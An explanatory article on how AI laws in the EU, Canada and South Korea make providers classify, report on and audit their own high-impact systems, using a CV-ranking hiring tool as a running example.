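# Self-assessment and self-audit of high-impact AI systems by their providers

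## What do self-assessment and self-audit mean in AI law?

In AI law, self-assessment means that the company supplying an AI system decides for itself whether certain legal rules cover the system and whether the system meets them. In a self-audit, the company checks its own product and conduct against those rules, or chooses and pays an outside firm to do so. Food processors, chemical plants and toy makers have worked under similar arrangements for decades. Versions for AI appear in the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025 without a final vote.

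For example, a company might sell software that scores the CVs submitted for a job and shows the recruiter the top ten. Depending on where its customers are, the company may have three duties. It has to classify the tool, which means deciding whether the tool is one of the systems to which the law applies extra obligations. It has to tell an authority if the tool causes serious harm. And it has to audit the tool against the legal requirements, or hire someone else to do it.

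Classification depends heavily on how the company describes its product. In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, software that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule the ranking, while software that only extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt. The test is the tool's intended purpose, which Article 3 of the AI Act, in the Commission's online edition, bases on the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A search function that returned CVs in order of fit would make the two products harder to tell apart. The company itself decides which category its software belongs to before the first sale.

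A provider must report more than physical injuries. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that marked down every applicant over fifty could therefore cause a serious incident even if no one was physically hurt.

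For the audit, EU law requires a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a system meets the legal requirements. Providers of hiring tools carry it out alone, under a procedure called internal control, as Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. New York City, by contrast, bars employers from using such a tool unless an outside auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU's classification rules and main provider duties will not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027, because an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026.

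### Providers, deployers and high-impact systems

The CV company is the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A bank that builds hiring software for its own recruiters is both. "High-impact system" is a general term for any AI system that a law singles out for extra duties because of the harm it could do. The EU Act's term is "high-risk".

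The provider and the deployer also have different information about a system. The provider knows how it trained and tested the software, while the employer sees which applicants the software rejected. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, an analysis of the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) point out that a provider needs its customers' cooperation to follow a system's performance after sale.

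### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a structured process that compares past or present behaviour with principles, regulations or norms. The subject can be a person, part of an organisation or a technology, so an auditor of the CV company might examine its ranking software or how it handles complaints about that software. Under a definition by the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, which Berendt and colleagues adopt, the auditor also delivers findings and recommendations to the company, the public, a regulator or a court.

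An audit checks a system against a standard, whereas an evaluation may only measure how the system performs. Suppose a test finds that the software puts 18 per cent of male applicants in its top tier and 12 per cent of equally qualified women. An auditor compares that result with a rule on discrimination and reports whether the company has met the rule.

An impact assessment is an attempt to identify in advance whom a particular use of a system could harm and what the user will do about it. The EU Act requires public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to carry one out before first use. A clothing chain that screens shop staff does not have to do one, even though its software is high-risk. Certification is the issuing of a formal document, usually based on an external audit, which attests that a system or an organisation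 meets a standard. A provider under internal control signs its own declaration of conformity, so no outside body confirms that the CV tool conforms.

Who does the auditing also matters. In a first-party audit, the CV company's own staff audit the system. In a second-party audit, a customer or partner does, such as a large employer that tests the software before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outsider with no stake in the result, such as a university group that takes money from neither side.

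An audit firm that the CV company selects and pays is harder to classify. Some writers refuse to call its work third-party or independent because of the payment, according to Berendt and colleagues, while others accept the label if the firm manages its conflicts of interest. The term "self-commissioned audit" describes the arrangement without settling the dispute. It distinguishes two facts that the word "external" conflates: the auditor works for a separate firm, and the audited company is that firm's client.

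External audits reduce the concern that a company will judge itself too favorably, as Mökander and colleagues note, but the auditors often cannot see how the company built the system and so have little influence on its design. Internal auditors can intervene while engineers are still designing the system, but they are at greater risk of colluding with the colleagues whose work they check.

### Why legislatures delegate

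Legislatures leave these duties to providers mainly because providers know more about their own systems. The CV company knows what data it trained on, which shortcuts its engineers took and which customers have complained. An official would have to get all of this from the company before forming a view. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, list this as an advantage of delegation. They add that managers are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves, and that delegation takes some of the burden off agencies with small enforcement budgets.

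The variety of systems strengthens the case for self-assessment. The Commission's employment page gives nine examples of high-risk recruitment software alone, from a vision test for pilots to a tool that targets job advertisements at selected users, and a provider can retrain any of them between inspections. Mökander and colleagues also observe that the skills for auditing AI were only beginning to develop when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Five years later, the EU's legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In the same text, they urged the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, enough permanent specialists.

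Coglianese and Lazer also offer a theory of when delegation makes sense. A regulator can prescribe the technology a firm must use or set a result it must reach. It can also intervene at the planning stage by requiring the firm to analyse its own risks and write procedures to control them, which they call management-based regulation. Food safety is one of their cases. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which tends to miss microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to map their processing steps, find the points where they can stop contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. The plants need no prior approval for these plans, but inspectors may read them, take samples and find a violation later.

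They argue that the approach is most justified where the regulator cannot cheaply measure the result and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for a single technical rule to work. Hiring software seems to meet both conditions, and no authority tracks what happens to the applicants it ranks low.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that firms lack the motivation to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know, so the information gap that justifies delegation also makes poor work hard to detect. Market pressure can make up for some of this, since a food company whose products make people ill will not last long. It probably helps less with CV screening, where the customer is the employer and the person at risk is an applicant who seldom learns how the software scored them. How the duty is drafted also matters. A Massachusetts law required firms to write plans for reducing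 their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry them out, and the public could not read the plans.

Enforced self-regulation is a related idea that gives the state a stronger role. John Braithwaite named it in 1982 and developed it with Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Each firm writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the state can punish the firm for breaking them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government in management-based schemes as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do so.

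The EU AI Act comes more directly from product-safety law. Since 1985, European legislators have set only essential requirements for many goods and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. The current version of this approach is the New Legislative Framework. If a manufacturer follows the official standards, its product is presumed to comply, and for many products the manufacturer may declare compliance itself.

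Berendt and colleagues doubt that the method carries over well to AI. They argue that writing such standards involves legal and ethical choices that need public debate, and that large companies dominate the committees. The objection has force for hiring tools, because deciding how big a gap between men's and women's scores is tolerable is different from deciding how sharp the edge of a toy may be. But officials would not necessarily make that decision better without the providers' data, so the argument for delegation remains strong here.

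### What the state keeps

Even under delegation, public authorities keep powers to check and correct. In the EU, most of these powers belong to the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale. Under Article 6 of the Act, a provider that claims an exemption for its CV tool must write down its reasons before sale, register the tool in an EU database and give the reasons to an authority on request. For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives the authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where their task requires it. They can get source code only if they need it to judge conformity and have either exhausted the checks they can make with documents and data or found those checks insufficient.

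The AI Office has the same role for the systems it supervises. The European Union's amending regulation sets out its powers to inspect premises, impose fines, and order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which takes back or disables systems that customers already have.

Under Chapter XII of the Act, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request carry a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case, so a CV company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000 and €100,000 respectively.

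These powers have no effect until an official uses them. An authority that relies on providers to classify their own systems and report their own incidents may have little to prompt it to request the file.

### How self-assessment fails

A provider makes an honest error when it misreads the rules in good faith, or tests with care and misses a fault. The EU rules make such errors easy. In the 2026 amendment, the legislators conceded that the old definition of "safety component", on which the classification of many products depends, was not clear enough for providers to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, due by February 2026, were still a draft open for comment that July. In one of the draft's examples, the Commission exempts a CV-filing tool as a "narrow procedural task" but mistakenly cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

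A company can also make self-serving judgements in good faith. When the facts allow two readings and one would spare the company months of work, its staff can come to find that reading more convincing. The CV company might reason that its ranking has no material influence on hiring because a human recruiter makes every decision. Under the Commission's draft, this argument fails where the ranking is a primary input to the shortlist. But the provider still has to judge how heavily its customers rely on the tool, and it has an incentive to underestimate that reliance.

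Concealment, by contrast, means that the provider knows the truth and hides it. It might describe the product in its file as a CV organiser while its sales staff promise employers a ranked shortlist, or learn that the software marks down older applicants and report nothing. Under EU law, sales material counts towards a system's intended purpose, so a mismatch between that material and the file can reveal the concealment. When authorities set a fine, they also consider whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported the infringement itself.

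Clearer guidance and worked examples should reduce honest errors, but they will not stop a company that means to deceive. A reviewer with no stake in the outcome can correct self-serving judgement, provided they see enough of the system to disagree. To counter concealment, an authority needs evidence that the provider did not select, such as the authority's own test results, raw logs or complaints from applicants.

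Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a provider failed to detect a harm or knew about it and concealed it. Berendt and colleagues cite a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, a harm that they say internal checks did not "detect or disclose". Clearer guidance would help only with failures to detect harm, which may be honest errors.

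## How did Canada's proposed AI law divide duties between companies and the state?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, would have made companies classify their own AI systems, report harm the systems caused and pay for any audit the government ordered. The Canadian government introduced it in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, alongside two proposed privacy laws. Officials could have read a company's records, ordered an audit and prosecuted, but the original text gave them no power to audit a system themselves.

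### The bill as tabled

AIDA applied to private companies that supplied or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or countries. It exempted federal institutions, along with products controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the original wording with the later changes. Under the original wording, anyone who designed, developed, supplied or operated a system was responsible for it, so the maker of CV-ranking software and the employer using it would have had the same core duties.

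Section 7 required the company responsible for an AI system to assess whether the system was high-impact. Section 5 defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations, which the cabinet was to write later, along with rules on how to carry out the assessment.

A company that judged its system to be high-impact had to take steps against harm and biased output (section 8), monitor whether those steps worked (section 9) and publish a plain-language description of the system (section 11). Other companies had none of these duties but still had to record the reasons for their assessment, though only "in general terms" (section 10).

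Section 12 required a company to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if the use of a high-impact system resulted, or was likely to result, in material harm. The bill did not define "material", as the Library of Parliament pointed out in its summary, and left that to regulations too.

The bill defined harm as injury to a person's body or mind, damage to their property, or financial loss. It defined biased output separately, as output that disadvantaged someone without justification on a ground such as sex or race. Companies had to guard against both, but section 12 required them to report only harm. If the CV software marked down women, its maker would apparently not have had to tell the minister unless the women also suffered a material harm, such as lost pay.

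Under section 13, the minister could demand the general records, including the reasons for a classification, without suspecting anything. To demand more detailed records under section 14, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output.

Section 15 would have let the minister order an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken one of its duties under sections 6 to 12 or ignored an order to produce records. The minister could have told the company to hire an independent auditor or to conduct the audit itself, so the company's own staff might have audited the suspected breach. In either case, the company would have had to pay for the audit and hand over the report. Regulations would have set the auditor's qualifications, but the bill did not define "independent" for an auditor hired by the company.

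The minister could order the company to act on the audit report and stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that breached its duties, or gave false information to the minister or an independent auditor, committed an offence. The maximum fine was C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater. Due diligence was a defence, so a company that had classified its system carefully but wrongly would have had a good chance of avoiding conviction.

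### How far the 2023 amendments went

In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a long set of amendments to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. He wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. The amendments came with a guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED).

The new text tied the definition to a list. A system was high-impact if a person could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within a listed class. ISED (2023) proposed seven classes:

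- decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay and dismissal
- decisions about who receives a service, at what cost and in what order
- the use of biometric data to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which Health Canada already assessed before sale
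- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
- assistance to police officers in their law enforcement work

The cabinet could change the list by regulation, after considering the severity of the possible effects and whether another law already dealt with them.

This would have mostly settled the question for the CV company. Its product ranks job applicants, which ISED gave as an example of the first class, and the class had no exemption for minor or preparatory tasks like the one in the EU Act. Under the wording "may reasonably be concluded", the company's sincere belief would not have been enough.

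Companies would still have had some discretion. The test depended on a system's intended use, which a company describes in its own documents, and customers may use the product differently. One committee witness, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, insisted that the law was about systems used in a high-impact context, not about high-impact systems. ISED also intended the duties to scale with risk, so that a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal mitigation. A company that could no longer deny that its tool was high-impact could still have argued that the tool posed little risk.

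The amendments would also have removed a useful duty to record reasons. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Legislative advances in the world of artificial intelligence* notes that the classes would replace the duty to assess in section 7, and the duty to record the reasons went with it. Companies would still have had to decide whether the classes covered them, but a company that decided they did not would no longer have had to record why.

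In exchange, a new section 14 let the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner demand a company's assessment and the relevant information. The Commissioner then had to tell the company in writing, with reasons, whether they agreed with the assessment. A disagreement carried no direct penalty. Before the minister could order the company to comply, the Commissioner would have needed reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and would have had to open an audit.

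ISED also rewrote the reporting duty, moving it from everyone responsible for a system to whoever managed its operations, which for hiring software might be the employer. If the operator had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm were failing, it had to investigate. If it confirmed the suspicion, it had to report to the Commissioner and stop the system until it had fixed the problem. ISED wanted this to include near misses, where only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

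Stopping a dangerous system is sensible, but tying that duty to the operator's own finding of harm gave operators a reason not to investigate thoroughly. An employer that confirmed the harm would have to stop using its software, but if it found the evidence inconclusive, it could keep using the software and report nothing.

The biggest change was to audits. The Commissioner could now conduct one directly, enter business premises, copy data and test the system. The company would pay only for audits it carried out or commissioned. The Commissioner could also order or conduct an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that a company was likely to break the rules, whereas the original text required reasonable grounds to believe that it already had.

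ISED also proposed requiring a qualified third party to assess, before sale, whether the supplier had met its duties, but only for general-purpose systems, meaning those designed for many fields and tasks. Hiring software and most other products on the list would have needed no outside review before the first sale.

### Objections and replies

Many early objections were that the bill settled too little. In a March 2023 debate recorded on openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May called its definition of high-impact a tautology, since it referred readers to regulations that nobody had written. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked. An MP on the committee, also quoted on openparliament.ca, said companies were uneasy about facing criminal liability under rules with so little detail.

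The government answered that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to set the details in a statute. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented the bill as a first step towards a new regulatory system. The seven classes largely met May's objection, but many of a company's duties for a high-impact system still depended on future regulations.

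The list brought new complaints from business. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the committee that the government had abandoned a principles-based model for a piecemeal one with "countless unintended consequences". The Chamber had already suggested separating AIDA from the privacy parts of the bill to allow more consultation. In a letter of March 2024, catalogued as *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), industry representatives objected to the class covering "services", a word that could include much of ordinary commerce. These complaints are in some tension with the earlier ones, because a short list of broad classes gives companies certainty partly by making it harder for them to argue that they fall outside it.

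Critics also objected to the regulator's place in government. The Commissioner was to be a senior official in the minister's department, and the original text assigned the Commissioner to assist the minister. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that digital rights advocates thought this gave the Commissioner too little independence. Yuka Sai, a committee witness, argued in testimony on openparliament.ca that the bill denied independent oversight altogether. ISED acknowledged the concern that a department charged with growing the industry would also be policing it.

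The government responded with amendments that wrote the Commissioner's powers into the bill, so that they no longer depended on delegation by the minister. The Commissioner would also have had to refuse a ministerial request for an audit made without reasonable grounds, and to publish an annual report. But the office stayed inside ISED, and the minister kept the power to order a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister appointed no Commissioner, the minister would exercise the Commissioner's powers, so a minister who disliked independent enforcement could have left the post empty.

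The amendments kept the requirement of suspicion before an audit. This requirement is hard to defend for hiring software, because applicants who never see their scores have little basis for a complaint. AIDA also had no procedure for public complaints. The amended version required operators to let users give feedback, but that feedback went to the operator. Much of the evidence that might have raised suspicion would therefore have come from the companies' own records and harm reports.

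A new section 26.1 would also have let bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission share what they knew with the regulator. Requiring grounds for suspicion protects companies from costly audits and intrusive searches without cause. But the bill could have kept that requirement and added random inspections of a few systems a year, which would have tested companies that nobody had reason to suspect.

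The bill defined harm as harm to an individual, and critics told The Logic that the law should also address collective harms and workers' rights. If the CV software gave everyone from one neighbourhood a slightly lower score, for example, few applicants could show that they lost a job because of it, but over thousands of applications the neighbourhood would lose many jobs. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, published civil society recommendations that also criticized the bill and its amendments for not addressing the right of Indigenous peoples to control their own data.

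ISED accepted part of the argument. It put content moderation on the list of high-impact systems because of its cumulative effects on society, and the cabinet would have had to consider effects on society when changing the list. But the definition of harm stayed the same, so the operator of a system listed for its effects on a community would still have had to report only serious harm to individuals.

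More broadly, Champagne argued that an imperfect law was better than waiting. In his letter to the committee, he warned that delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years and make harms hard to address later.

### How the bill died, and what followed

The House approved Bill C-27 in principle in April 2023, by votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022). The committee then spent 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024 without sending it back to the House. The bill and the amendments lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. No company ever classified a system under AIDA, so the case provides evidence about how to draft such duties, but not about how well companies would have performed them.

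After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* reports that more than 11,000 people took part in a 30-day consultation Solomon held that September. The government at first signalled that it would focus on getting businesses to adopt AI. By May 2026, public debate had moved towards safety and social effects, according to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*.

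Canada's AI strategy, "AI for All", appeared on 4 June 2026. Lawyers at Miller Thomson concluded that it contained no comprehensive AI law and that the government was not considering one for now. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's National AI Strategy* likewise reported no sign that Ottawa meant to reintroduce legislation modelled on AIDA.

Eleven days later Solomon tabled Bill C-36 to replace the federal privacy law for private companies. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of carrying out the strategy. The bill would give people rights concerning automated decisions and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. But the law professor Michael Geist does not expect it to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*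 (2026). The independent privacy commissioner would not enforce it, and the government plans a new digital regulator for privacy and online safety. The experts in Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* disagreed about this plan.

Solomon rejects the charge that AI in Canada is unregulated. In November 2026 he pointed out that nobody can release an AI medical device without approval (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). For the most advanced models, he cited another C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose work includes model testing and incident reporting. He and Carney have also proposed an international Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing and incident reporting. A regulator must approve a medical device before it is sold, but CV software needs no such approval,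 and Canada still has no general AI statute requiring the software's maker to classify it, report harm or submit to an audit.

Provinces have started to legislate on narrower problems. In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*).

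## How does a provider decide whether its system is high-impact?

In both the EU and South Korea, the company makes the first decision on how to classify its system, and must do so before supplying it. In the EU, the company compares the system with lists of products and uses, then checks whether an exemption applies. In South Korea, the company compares the system with a list of areas and weighs how serious the effects could be, and may ask the science ministry if it cannot decide. The Korean law has been in force since 22 January 2026. The EU's classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so no European provider has yet had to defend a decision under them.

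### The EU test

The provider starts with Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex I lists these laws. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Some of these laws let a manufacturer follow official standards instead of using the outside body. EU legislators confirmed in the 2026 amendment that manufacturers keep this choice, so a system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) without any outsider examining it.

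*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its provider intended.

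In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component. Software that sends cars to the busiest floors is a convenience, but it would also be a safety component if a fault in it could make a car move with its doors open.

If Article 6(1) does not apply, the provider checks Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The Commission can add a use within these areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

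A system with a listed use can still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions, which recital 53 of the Act illustrates:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
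- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by polishing the language of a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A program that flags a teacher's unusual marks could qualify.
- It prepares material for a later assessment, for example by translating documents.

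An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or reliability. If a bank's model scores loan applicants, the bank therefore cannot exempt it by showing that a clerk reviews every score.

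The Commission may add or change conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Neither kind of change may lower the overall level of protection.

The duties to record the reasons for an exemption, under Article 6(4), and to register the system in the EU database, under Article 49(2), apply only to systems that fall within Annex III. A company that decides its product is not a recruitment tool at all does not have to record or register anything, even though it is making a broader claim than a company that claims an exemption. An authority would probably have to find such a product through a complaint or its own market checks.

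### How authorities correct a classification

Under Article 80, if a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system its provider has treated as exempt is high-risk, it must evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into line with the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline.

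The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Article 80 sets no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time.

This is fair to companies that misread a difficult text, but it also means a company risks fairly little by reading the text optimistically. If it claims a doubtful exemption and loses, it may only have to do the work it would otherwise have done earlier. Having to do that work against a deadline, with customers already using the product, is some deterrent. To fine the company for evasion, the authority would have to prove that it intended to evade the rules, and a carefully written assessment would make that difficult even if its conclusion was wrong.

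Authorities may also run checks without waiting for a complaint, and Article 80 directs them to the EU database for information. How useful those checks are depends partly on what providers have to enter in the database.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempted systems. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argued that these systems are not high-risk, so their providers should not have to do the paperwork.

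The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the change in a joint opinion in January 2026. They argued that it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to.

The European Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register. In the final regulation, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they also wanted it to cost less. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that registration remains mandatory and that Annex VIII, which sets the content of each entry, now requires less information. Providers no longer have to publish a short summary of their grounds for the exemption, as the original annex required.

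Removing the summary from the public entry seems to save little work, because the provider still has to write the full assessment. The loss of scrutiny is larger, because a trade union or rival company can still see that a provider has claimed an exemption but can no longer spot and report a weak argument for it. An authority can request the full reasons, but it must choose which files to request without seeing even a summary.

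### Dates and draft guidelines

The start date of 2 December 2027 applies to all Annex III systems, not only hiring tools. For AI in Annex I products, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft guidelines were already based on both dates while the amendment was still a proposal, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under Article 111, systems on the market before the rules apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore benefit considerably from releasing an Annex III system in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

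The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after "various delays" (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The three documents cover general principles, Annex I and Annex III, and the public could comment on them until 23 June. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the examples as non-exhaustive and open to updating.

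A provider cannot rely on the guidelines as law, even once they are final. The European Commission's document on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Article 80 requires authorities to use the guidelines when they review an exemption, so a provider that departs from a published example should expect to explain why.

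According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Annex III document divides its examples into systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that fall within a listed use but are exempt. Some classifications depend on who uses the system. Cuatrecasas (2026), a Spanish law firm, notes that AI used by a judicial authority can be high-risk, but a lawyer's research tool is not, because the lawyer does not act on the authority's behalf.

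The drafts also address agentic systems, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the rules cover linked systems that coordinate their actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider apparently could not avoid the rules by having one agent read applications, another compare them and a third write the shortlist.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

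For the largest general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, the Act replaces much of this judgement with a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps such as additions or multiplications).

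A developer can estimate the total before training starts. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The total also includes computing used to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning, so a developer just under the threshold must keep counting after the main training run.

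Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and publishes a list of the models it has designated.

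A compute threshold is easier to apply than Article 6(3), and a false figure is easier to disprove because large training runs leave invoices, logs and power bills. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations. The Commission can change the threshold to account for this, and it can also designate models below it, which partly addresses the problem.

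The duty to notify has applied since August 2025. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models a year later (이 and 남, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, ZDNet Korea, 2026). South Korea has a similar rule with a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. That rule triggers separate safety duties and does not affect whether a system is high-impact.

### South Korea's review and confirmation procedure

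Article 33 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires all companies that develop AI or offer products or services built with it ("AI business operators") to review in advance whether their AI is high-impact. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains how a company should do this in 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a legal column for the news site iNews24.

A provider first checks whether its AI is used in one of ten areas listed in the Act. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment and decisions with a major effect on people's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. The cabinet can add more areas by decree. Lee stresses that the test depends on what the AI does, not the company's industry, so a car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls within the hiring area.

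In the second step, the company judges how serious the effects could be. Under the ministry's guidelines, it considers the scope and severity of the risk, how often harm could occur, what a malfunction would cause and how much people are actually involved in the decision. A system is high-impact only if it meets the criteria in both steps.

A company that is still unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification. It applies online with a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The ministry asks companies to complete their own review first and to apply only if they need a further check. The ministry may set up an expert committee to advise it on a request.

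The government's late-2025 draft of the enforcement decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer and allowed one 30-day extension. Lee advises companies to include the wait in their launch schedules.

The EU Act contains no such procedure, although the European Parliament proposed a similar one in 2023. Under that proposal, a provider claiming that its system posed no significant risk would have notified the national authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act replaced this with the written assessment and the register. The Korean procedure helps a company that wants to classify its system correctly, but it does little about one that would rather not know, because the company decides whether to ask.

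By September 2026, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online consultations about the Act, including 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, a report in the Electronic Times. Only the labelling of AI-generated content prompted more consultations. These consultations are informal and do not settle a classification. Because they are not formal requests, their number does not show how often the ministry has disagreed with a company.

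Much of the uncertainty concerns the phrase "significant impact". Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that people can reasonably read it in different ways, and that binding legislation, rather than a ministerial notice, should define it. At a November seminar, lawyer Kang Ji-won asked whether the listed areas extend to insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

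Kang also pointed to a possible gap in who has to carry out the review. The Act applies to companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own model to screen loans could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act, including any duty to tell applicants about the model. She did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out. The EU Act does so by treating a company that develops a system for its own use as a provider.

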